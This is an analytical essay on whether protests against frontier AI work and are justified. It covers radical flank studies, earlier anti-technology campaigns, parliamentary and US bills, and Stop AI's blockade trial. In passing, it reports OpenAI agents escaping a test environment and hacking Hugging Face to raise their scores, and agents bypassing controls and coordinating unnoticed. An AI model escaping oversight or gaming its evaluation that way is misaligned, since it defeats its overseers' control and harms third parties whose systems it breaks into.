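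In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the effect in two experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one group, whose aims and tactics varied, and then about a moderate group whose description never changed. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals blocked traffic, poured animal blood and entrails over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, they damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

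People who had read about radical tactics supported the moderate group slightly more. In the climate experiment, support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100, about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). The effect in the animal rights experiment was about the same size. Radical aims without radical tactics made little difference. Radical tactics also did not reduce support for climate policy or willingness to eat less meat.

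In the animal rights experiment, average support for the radical group was 0.95 points lower when it used radical tactics, while support for the moderate group was 0.24 points higher. The radical group therefore lost about four points for each point the moderate group gained. A movement could still benefit overall if its moderate groups are much larger or have more influence over lawmakers.

Simpson and colleagues admit that their design favoured a positive result, because participants learned about one group right after the other, so the contrast was fresh. They also warn that opponents could reverse the effect by persuading the public that the two groups are the same.

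The best test outside the laboratory is a study of Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its members spent a week in November 2022 climbing gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, to stop traffic. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people for Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again just after it. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate group.

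Average support for Friends of the Earth rose by a tiny amount, from 4.35 to 4.41 on the survey's scale, and the UN climate summit COP27, which overlapped with the protests, may account for some of the rise. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would also have heard more about both groups. Social Change Lab replies that if general interest in the climate were the explanation, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil should have gone with greater support for climate policy, and it didn't. This is a reasonable answer, but it also means the protest didn't measurably help the cause. There were weak signs of polarisation, with people already sceptical of climate groups becoming slightly more hostile to climate policy.

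Supporters of disruption have claimed more than this study can support. Ostarek and colleagues published it in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024, and the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites it as evidence that Friends of the Earth gained 2.02 million supporters. That number comes from a rise in the share of people who supported the group's goals, from 50.4% to 53.7%, and Social Change Lab itself acknowledged that COP27 could have caused the overall increase. The Fund finances disruptive climate groups, so it has an interest in interpreting the results favorably.

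Other researchers have found less evidence of the effect. The preprint on extreme climate tactics found no gain for a moderate group. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They compared Last Generation, which blocked roads, with Fridays for Future, which held authorised marches. When coverage of Last Generation increased, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future over the following weeks, and so did comments on left-leaning sites. Comments on right-leaning sites became more hostile. Over longer periods the benefit disappeared, and in left-leaning comments it reversed. People who comment on news sites don't represent the wider public, but the split between left and right is consistent with the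 hints of polarisation in Britain.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

Studies disagree partly because they measure reactions at different times. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that laboratory studies usually invent an activist group, so they measure the irritation people feel when they first encounter it. Surveys about real groups include people who have had months to get used to those groups or stop paying attention to them.

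The larger reason is that the studies measure different outcomes, and one campaign can do well on some and badly on others. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) follows Just Stop Oil through its three years of protests. Together with Social Change Lab's survey, it shows that the campaign's results were mixed.

| Outcome | Result | Source |
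|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the group | 92% of British adults had heard of it after the motorway protests | Social Change Lab |
| Understanding of its demand | 17 of 250 people could describe it accurately in July 2023 | Berglund and colleagues |
| Support for the group | 16% viewed it favourably: 33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservatives | Berglund and colleagues |
| Concern about climate change | Stayed high throughout | Berglund and colleagues |
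| Support for banning new oil and gas licences | Fell in mid-2023, then recovered by February 2025 | Berglund and colleagues |
| Government policy | A Labour government banned new North Sea licences; its Conservative predecessor cited the group to justify tougher protest laws | Berglund and colleagues |

A supporter could call this a victory, as Just Stop Oil did in March 2025 when it announced an end to its disruptive protests. Berglund and colleagues are more cautious, because nobody can know whether Labour would have adopted the ban anyway. They also doubt that the protests caused the 2023 dip in support, which occurred mainly among Conservative voters while the Conservative government was arguing that new licences would make Britain less dependent on Russia.

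Just Stop Oil's clearest success was in getting attention, though much of it was unhelpful. The number of British press articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of the group. But in the months when the group was most prominent, the press wrote about the protesters rather than licences. The *Daily Mail* called them "eco-zealots" or something similar in about a third of its articles.

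Conservative ministers also tried to use the radicals to discredit the moderates, with one calling Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Simpson and colleagues warned that this tactic could reverse the flank effect. Labour won the 2024 election anyway.

### Genetically modified crops and the nuclear freeze

AI campaigners often cite two earlier campaigns against a technology. The much smaller one got most of what it wanted, and the other didn't.

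In the mid-1980s most Europeans had never heard of genetically modified crops, and until 1990 Europe had almost no rules on them. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the EU had approved, and supermarkets took modified ingredients off their shelves. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new varieties, starting a moratorium that lasted until about 2002. By 2018 European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of these crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

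The protests were small. Activists blocked ships, tore up test fields and, dressed as superheroes, occupied the offices of the seed company Monsanto. The damage to the test fields made trials more expensive. It added £180,000 to the security bill for one British wheat experiment and contributed to a fall in European field trials from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

Historians attribute much of the success of protests against genetically modified crops to circumstances the protesters didn't create. Mad cow disease had destroyed trust in food regulators, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997 made genetic engineering seem sinister, although neither had anything to do with modified crops. Green parties sat in several governments, and each country could act alone. Shoppers had little reason to defend the crops, which offered them not much more than slightly lower prices.

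The fullest comparison with AI is by someone who has joined AI protests and who surveyed six historians of the dispute over genetically modified crops. The writer was optimistic about small protests but thought that a lack of political allies made an AI pause unlikely in the short run. The writer also argued in 2023 that biotechnology firms had lobbied harder than AI companies, but that argument is now much weaker. The biotechnology firms spent $140 million in the United States over about five years, while the pro-AI super PACs began with more than $100 million in 2025.

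The crop campaign is also an awkward precedent because most scientists think the crops are safe. A reader of the comparison complained that Europe's restrictions were a mistake, and its writer agreed that Europe had over-regulated. The campaign shows that a few activists can help stop a profitable technology, even when stopping it may be a mistake.

The nuclear freeze campaign, from which Irreplaceable took its slogan, drew far larger crowds than AI protests have. As many as a million people came to Central Park on June 12, 1982, to demand that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983. President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984, and the superpowers never adopted a freeze.

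In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for pushing Reagan towards negotiation. Others stress Reagan's horror of nuclear war, or Gorbachev's arrival in power in 1985. All three probably mattered, and we can't know what would have happened without the peace marches. Berglund and colleagues cite research on the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements which found that protest rarely changed policy by itself, but could contribute when public opinion was favourable and the movement had political allies.

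The nuclear freeze campaign had to contend with superpower rivalry, as would a campaign for an AI treaty, but it had two advantages. The governments it was trying to influence owned the weapons, whereas AI campaigners have to get governments to restrain private companies. Satellites could also count missile silos, while inspectors would find it harder to tell what a data centre is computing.

### What should carry over to AI?

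Nobody appears to have published an experiment on AI protests. The closest recent work is a preregistered survey experiment by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It examined why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue and what people knew and believed about its economic effects, but not how they react to a blockade or a march. Earlier experiments by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning non-profit, found that media coverage of extinction risk increased support for a pause. Those experiments don't show whether the same message would increase support if protesters delivered it during a blockade.

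The Tea Party figures are a poor guide for such a small movement. The 300 people who marched in London in February 2026 were about 0.003% of the city's population, a thirtieth of the increase in attendance behind the 1.9-point estimate. The Tea Party could also channel its new activists into an existing party, and AI campaigners don't have one. But protests of any size could work the way the Tea Party rallies did. If marches help mainly by creating organisers, the number of people who march matters less than the number still active a year later, which PauseAI could easily count.

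Public worry about AI is high, which makes it more like the cases where protest has helped. Campaigners don't need to convince most people that AI is dangerous, but they do need to make the issue matter more when people vote. Just Stop Oil's effect on coverage of oil licences suggests that a small group can raise an issue's profile. But it failed to explain its demand, and groups with more complicated demands could have the same problem. Views on AI are also less partisan than views on climate change, so a badly received protest could do more harm by giving people their first reason to pick a side.

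The radical flank effect is the finding least likely to carry over to AI protests. Friends of the Earth was a household name, and 87% of British adults had heard of Just Stop Oil even before the motorway protests. Few people could tell PauseAI from Stop AI, so a contrast between them would mean little, and blame could easily spread from one to the other. The positive results also came from groups that threw stones or blocked a motorway. A few people sitting outside OpenAI's office may be too mild to make other groups look moderate. The evidence that groups lose support when they use extreme tactics is much stronger, and there is no obvious reason why AI groups would be an exception.

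Most of this research measures public reactions, so it provides little evidence about how well pressure on a handful of companies works. The crop campaign could turn shoppers against supermarkets, but AI companies rely on investors willing to fund years of losses, and many of their users pay nothing. AI companies' employees may have more influence. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. But giving up one contract is much easier than giving up frontier AI, so this case only modestly supports campaigns aimed at employees.

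AI protests also include people who have worked on the technology. *Out of the labs and into the streets* cites earlier research in which people saw a danger as greater when a scientist committed civil disobedience over it. The paper also cites a German study that followed the same people over time and found that climate protests raised concern by about the same amount whatever form they took. If both findings hold for AI, a researcher who resigns and joins a lawful march might raise nearly as much concern as one who gets arrested, with less risk of a backlash.

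## What have the AI campaigns changed so far?

The campaigns have persuaded well over a hundred British politicians to sign a warning about superintelligence, and one group wrote a bill that an MP took to Parliament. Nobody has halted frontier AI development, though, and street protests had very little influence on what governments and AI companies did in 2026. Governments and companies responded much more to warnings from inside the companies and to AI agents that escaped their makers' control.

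Something usually changes after a protest, so it is easy to give a campaign too much credit. A campaign deserves credit if the result came after it acted, the decision-makers cited it, and no other cause explains the result as well. Politicians and executives rarely admit that a protest influenced them, so their failure to cite a campaign is only slight evidence against its influence. A good alternative explanation is stronger evidence, and events in 2026 provided several.

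### Signatures, debates and a bill in Britain

ControlAI's signatures pass this test most clearly. The group had no contacts among British politicians when it began approaching them in December 2024, asking them to sign a statement that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" and that the most powerful AI needs binding regulation. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 had signed by May 5, 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did the work, and roughly half the politicians they met who hadn't already backed the campaign later signed.

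The post's writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they invited ControlAI to comment on their draft, so their praise for its efficiency deserves somewhat less weight. But politicians have also cited the campaign. In a January 2026 Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a peer described the campaign's proposals and said more than 100 parliamentarians backed it.

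The year's alarming news can't explain most of these signatures either. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counted more than 110 British supporters by January. That was before Anthropic revealed in April that its Mythos model could find and exploit long-hidden security flaws, and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

ControlAI won these signatures by lobbying, and protest had almost nothing to do with it. ControlAI doesn't hold demonstrations, and lgonza estimates that even its supporters' emails to politicians, more than 10,000 of them in Britain, produced only five to ten of the 125 signatures. Signing also commits a politician to much less than voting for a law does. And ControlAI has had little access to ministers, who had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the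 end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

ControlAI also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords, though campaigners weren't the only people raising the subject there. According to the House of Lords Library, the question peers were due to debate on January 8, 2026 quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on AI systems that might evade human control.

PauseAI has won less in Parliament, but its ordinary members did more of the work. In 2025 they emailed their MPs about an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without details of safety testing. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that sixty lawmakers signed the letter. That December, the MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety thanked two PauseAI organisers for helping to prepare it,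 according to the transcript (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A politician's public thanks are about the best evidence one can expect that lobbying worked, but they don't show that PauseAI's marches helped.

The biggest parliamentary result is the bill to ban superintelligence that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced on September 8, 2026. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says that ControlAI drafted it. The long title of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* matches the reported wording of Sobel's ban almost exactly. An AI accident might have made MPs more willing to listen, but someone would still have had to draft the bill.

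The bill is unlikely to become law. Very few bills from individual MPs do, and the government had already refused to support this one, although it was "exploring" narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

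Lord Goldsmith, who signed that letter, also asked the government what it was doing about international rules for superintelligence. The September 28 reply in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restated the existing policy that current regulators oversee most AI at the point of use.

Ministers became more worried, but the reason is less clear. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told MPs only that they should take the possibility of superintelligence seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By September 2026 he was reporting that AI agents had bypassed technical controls and reached outside systems. In the same statement, he described £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He attributed the government's action to the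 incidents and didn't mention the campaigners.

On November 30, nine days after PauseAI marched to Downing Street, Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He also set up a cabinet committee on the subject. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) traces his concern to conversations with AI company leaders and the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body. He had also just dealt with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and suspected the attackers had used AI. Compared with these reasons, the march of several hundred people explains very little of why he acted.

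ControlAI has a slightly better claim. The September letter had urged Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and he promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda. But he didn't propose the ban the letter called for, and a prime minister this worried about AI would probably have raised it there anyway.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar comes closer to the protesters' demands than any other proposal by prominent American politicians. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

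Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some existing models arguably do that already.

Sanders gave his reasons for the bill when he announced it on September 3. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, leads with recent incidents, above all the one in July in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated with each other. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop development if their systems became too dangerous, and accuses them of doing little to keep those promises. It doesn't mention any protest.

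Advocates had already reached Sanders before the incident. In February, according to Transformer, he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have argued for years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Sanders had also already proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The meeting may well have helped turn Sanders from a critic of the industry's power and wealth into an opponent of superintelligence, but that is a guess based on the timing. If so, the change came from private persuasion. Irreplaceable launched only weeks before the bill, too late to have influenced it much.

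The bill has almost no chance of passing for now. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) called passage unlikely in a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. The Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

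### The votes against data centres

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. These votes can stop or delay construction, so they have a more immediate effect than a petition or an unpassed bill. Local groups were mainly responsible for the results. Their members complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and usually weren't trying to prevent superintelligence.

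The trend also started well before the national campaign for a freeze. Transformer cites a Data Center Watch report that found a "sharp escalation" in local activism in the second quarter of 2025, more than a year before Irreplaceable existed. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* that by July 2026 a moratorium on data centres was "going mainstream" among Democrats. Irreplaceable's walkout took place two weeks before election day, too late to put a measure on the ballot. It might have brought out extra voters, but nobody seems to have measured that.

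Companies can still build elsewhere. If local refusals ever limited the supply of computing power, they would slow frontier AI, but most of the credit would belong to people whose aims differ from PauseAI's.

### The companies and their employees

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for help with slowing AI down. It came 17 days after hundreds of people marched between AI company offices in San Francisco, and at first looks like a win for the protesters. The number of signatories later reached 1,324 and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

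The employees asked for much less than the marchers. PauseAI wants an actual slowdown. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) says the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary.

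OpenAI's management also supported the letter. Sam Altman said the company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI would be unlikely to help write the demand if it were giving in to outside pressure.

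Axios points to other causes. After the Mythos announcement in April, Anthropic called on June 4 for a globally coordinated way to pause, disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company to improve their scores. The break-in is a better explanation for the letter's reception than for its origin, because the organisers may well have started collecting signatures before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's June warning and the employees' experience of fast-improving models would have given them reason enough to start.

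Altman said the break-in also forced OpenAI to stop training its models for a time. This was one company's response to its own security failure and fell far short of the international halt PauseAI wants, but no protest outside OpenAI's offices is known to have led to even a temporary pause.

The best case for the protesters' influence on companies is that Anthropic called for a coordinated mechanism less than three months after Stop the AI Race rallied outside its office in March. One of the rally's demands, as Transformer described it, was that chief executives commit to pause if everyone else did. But executives were already saying similar things. According to a bill text from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Altman said in 2023 that leading developers would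 need to coordinate. The protesters may have been holding executives to their own words more than changing their minds, which is still a reasonable use of a protest.

The timing of events in September is evidence against the protesters' influence. Jacob Coxon resigned and gave his warning on September 8. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the extinction risk the same day, and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on September 10 that AI might kill everyone. On September 12, Amodei published his call to slow the pace of improvement. Irreplaceable collected all four statements for its campaign.

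PauseAI UK demonstrated at Downing Street on September 15, and the Dreamforce rally followed two days later. Neither could have caused earlier statements. Coxon's resignation led to the emergency protest, so in that case an insider influenced the protesters. Warnings from Coxon and other researchers are also a more likely cause of Amodei's essay than any march, although he had already said that year that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

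In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed letting governments block risky training runs and making companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed the general pause that PauseAI wants.

Campaigners could reply that years of argument made it easier for insiders to speak. This is plausible, but AI researchers have long discussed the same worries among themselves, and several campaigners learned them in those circles. To separate the two influences, someone would have to ask the researchers what changed their minds. An employee's statement that protesters outside the office had mattered would be much better evidence than the fact that the campaigning came first.

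### What has stayed the same

AI companies are still releasing more powerful models. OpenAI launched Astra on the day Sanders announced his ban. It later shelved one successor that fell short of its internal safety standards, then released another in November. The companies that say they want to slow down together are still competing because, as their employees explained in a letter, none of them can risk stopping alone.

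The US government, the most important one for these campaigns, has barely changed its position. Three weeks after Sanders announced his bill, Donald Trump repeated that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", according to Roll Call. He also said the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. A treaty of the kind PauseAI wants would require Trump or a successor to give up the goal of winning superintelligence.

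The Hugging Face break-in also partly tested Joseph Miller's theory that a serious but survivable accident would bring a million people onto the streets. It was a small version of such an accident, and politicians and executives responded within weeks, but the largest marches since then have drawn only hundreds. An accident that killed people or shut down a hospital might bring out a far larger crowd, so the theory could still be right. The evidence so far suggests that accidents can change what leaders say without a mass movement.

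### Public opinion

Most Americans were already worried about AI before the protests had drawn more than a few dozen people. The polls below cover the period since then. Different organisations asked different questions, so comparing the polls can reveal only large changes.

| Date | Who was asked | Question, in substance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | American adults | Are you worried about extinction from AI? | 76% were |
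| Autumn 2023 | British respondents, YouGov | Do you support a global ban on AI smarter than humans? | 60% did |
| 2025 | The public, Seismic | Which risks from AI worry you? | Existential risk came last in every demographic group |
| Early 2026 | American voters, NBC News | Is your view of AI positive or negative? | More negative, on balance, than views of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency |
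| September 2026 | Americans, Quinnipiac | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% were somewhat or very concerned |
| October 2026 | American adults, AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% said too fast, 8% too slowly |

The share of Americans worried about extinction from AI was about the same in 2023 (76%) and 2026 (73%). The polls asked different questions, so the three-point difference is not meaningful, but there is no sign that three years of protest increased worry. A poll cited by Fortune in September 2026 found that concern about AI's effect on the environment has grown. This is consistent with the success of local campaigns against data centres, although news about electricity prices could explain both the growing concern and the campaigns' success.

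Worrying about AI is also different from supporting a halt. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want stricter testing, higher taxes on the companies or fewer chatbots at work. The British question about a global ban comes closer to the protesters' demand, but 60% already supported one in 2023, when protests in London drew a few people at a time. A ban is also easy to support in a poll that doesn't mention its drawbacks or who would enforce it.

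Polls on whether people approve of PauseAI, Stop AI or Irreplaceable are hard to find, so nobody can say with confidence whether the protesters are popular. Agreement with their cause is a poor guide to their popularity. Britons stayed worried about climate change throughout Just Stop Oil's campaign, but few liked the group.

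## Are blockades, occupations and hunger strikes justified as ways to stop AI?

An open, nonviolent blockade of an AI company can be defensible, but Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI, which led to a campaigner being jailed, is hard to justify as a way of stopping AI. The group chained the doors on a day when the office was closed, and it had barely tried its lawful options. Hunger strikes are easier to defend, because they break no law and the striker takes nearly all the risk.

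### From a chained door to a jail cell

On February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street in San Francisco. Sam Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they were about to lock the doors and invited anyone who agreed to join in. Guido Reichstadter locked the door handles together with a steel chain, and several members sat down in front. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* notes that the offices were closed that day, a Saturday. Members had been blocking OpenAI's doors since October 2024, and some already faced charges for it.

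OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's press release *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so police detained several of them and cut the chain.

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who had spent 40 years at City College of San Francisco, was one of those who refused. Prosecutors charged her with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot. Kirchner and Reichstadter also faced charges, including trespassing. All three admitted blocking the doors and said they were going to trial to publicise the danger from AI.

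Their lawyers wanted Sam Altman to testify. On November 3, 2025 (the date given by The Express Tribune), Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when a man climbed up and said he had a subpoena. The audience booed, and staff led him away. Landymore explained in *Sam Altman Gets Served Subpoena Live Onstage* that the man was an investigator for the Public Defender's Office, which had already tried to deliver the subpoena at OpenAI's headquarters and through its website. The court threw out the subpoena in December at the request of Altman's lawyers.

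By then Kaufmyn's co-defendants, Kirchner and Reichstadter, had further legal trouble. Kirchner missed a hearing on November 21, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. On December 4, police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI for allegedly violating an order to stay away. He was free again by the time Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026. No verdict against either man has been reported.

Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that she faced up to a year in jail, expected about 30 days, and was "willing to accept the consequences".

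The jury heard expert testimony from Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose warnings PauseAI has quoted. This was more than some courts have allowed. In Elon Musk's civil lawsuit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said Russell could testify only about risks she had found credible, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. But extinction mattered less in Musk's case, which was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit origins.

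It isn't clear whether the judge in Kaufmyn's case, Michael Begert, formally told jurors they could acquit on grounds of necessity. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reported that the jurors weren't convinced her fears justified breaking the law, which suggests they at least considered the argument. In June 2026 they found her guilty on all four counts.

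Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Begert then dismissed the business interference charge "because of first amendment issues". California's law on that offence exempts constitutionally protected activity, which may explain the ruling. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail but would serve seven, because each day served counts as two. She was also ordered to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. There is no sign of an appeal against the convictions.

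Kaufmyn went to jail on August 14, aged 69. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, which includes an interview with her from the county jail, says she is believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development. Her sentence was light compared with some that other activists have received. Fortune's *Gen Z activist gets jail time for liberating chickens from Perdue plant* (2025) describes a Californian sentenced to 90 days in jail for taking four chickens from a poultry plant, though one of the activist's convictions was for a felony.

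The other notable act of law-breaking had different organisers and aims. On August 10, 2026, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) names the organisers as the Sunrise Movement and a group called QuitGPT, which were asking politicians across more than 20 states to "Dump Big Tech". One student organiser talked about jobs, drinking water and companies buying elections. The protest does not seem to have changed any policy, and there is no report of what happened to the charges.

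### What makes law-breaking justified?

Most discussions of civil disobedience start with the American philosopher John Rawls, who described it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or government policies. He was writing about societies that are nearly just, where people have good reason to obey laws they dislike.

Rawls thought civil disobedience could be justified in a nearly just society if the injustice was serious and clear, and if ordinary political appeals had failed. Groups with equally good grievances also had to limit their law-breaking, because respect for the law might collapse if they all acted at once. A group that met these conditions still had to consider whether its protest was likely to achieve anything. Protesters who act openly and accept the penalty show that they reject a particular policy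 and not the rule of law.

Two later philosophers defend a wider range of protest. Kimberley Brownlee argues in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) that people have a moral right to civil disobedience if they hold a serious moral conviction, judge others by the same standard, accept the risks of acting on it and try to explain it to others. In her view, they have this right even if they turn out to be mistaken. She also thinks the law should often excuse them, so she doesn't require sincere protesters to accept punishment.

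In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law can also require people to break it. One of these reasons is the duty to rescue someone in serious danger when the rescuer can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. Delmas also defends some "uncivil" disobedience, which may be secret, offensive or even violent, provided that those who resist respect other people's basic interests and cause no more harm than necessary.

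The blockade easily meets Rawls's condition of publicity. Kirchner explained the protest through a bullhorn in front of reporters, and nobody hid their face or ran away. It was also nonviolent by most definitions. Nobody reported an injury, and only the protesters' own chain seems to have been damaged, so it may even have met PauseAI's stricter standard, which counts harm to property. Locking a door can be dangerous if anyone needs to get out, but there is no report that anyone did.

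It is much more doubtful that the injustice was clear. Rawls had in mind injustices like denying a minority the vote, which most citizens can recognise as wrong once someone forces them to look. He thought economic policy was usually a poor subject for civil disobedience because the facts are so disputed, and forecasts about superintelligence are at least as disputed. Campaigners reply that the injustice is the risk itself, which companies impose on everyone without asking. David Krueger said at Kaufmyn's press conference that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". This reply is good up to a point, since it's wrong to play Russian roulette with a stranger even if the gun doesn't fire. But the injustice is clear only if people agree that the risk is real, and many don't.

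The blockade met the condition of last resort least well. Rawls didn't require protesters to try every legal method, and accepted that some cases might be so extreme that they needn't try any first. But in early 2025 very few people had tried to stop AI by legal means. London's protests were still tiny, and ControlAI had only just begun approaching British politicians. After Kaufmyn's conviction, Stop AI itself began to focus on San Francisco's legislators, whom she called "the ones that need to stop those companies". The group could have approached them before blockading OpenAI.

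The Washington students have a similar problem. They complained that companies were buying politicians, but voters could remove those politicians in midterm elections less than three months away. The students did choose a better place to protest, though. They went on a Monday to a company's lobbying office, which is directly connected with laws on AI.

The blockade also had little chance of slowing OpenAI down because it took place on a Saturday, when hardly anyone goes to work. It worked better as publicity. Reichstadter said the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason Altman received a subpoena. They also led to a trial at which an eminent scientist testified. But the attention didn't last. Only one outlet, Gazetteer SF, responded to the press release for Kaufmyn's pre-trial press conference, and its reporter found that Stop AI was struggling to gain support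 in San Francisco even as public anger about AI grew.

Kaufmyn accepted her punishment and spoke to the press from jail. Pleading not guilty doesn't count against her, because a person can ask a jury for an acquittal and still accept its verdict. Reichstadter's case is less clear. If he returned to OpenAI's door in defiance of a judge's order, he was resisting the court's authority as well as OpenAI. But he announced the protest in advance and did not try to avoid arrest. Martin Luther King defied a court order when he marched in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, and few people now think he was wrong.

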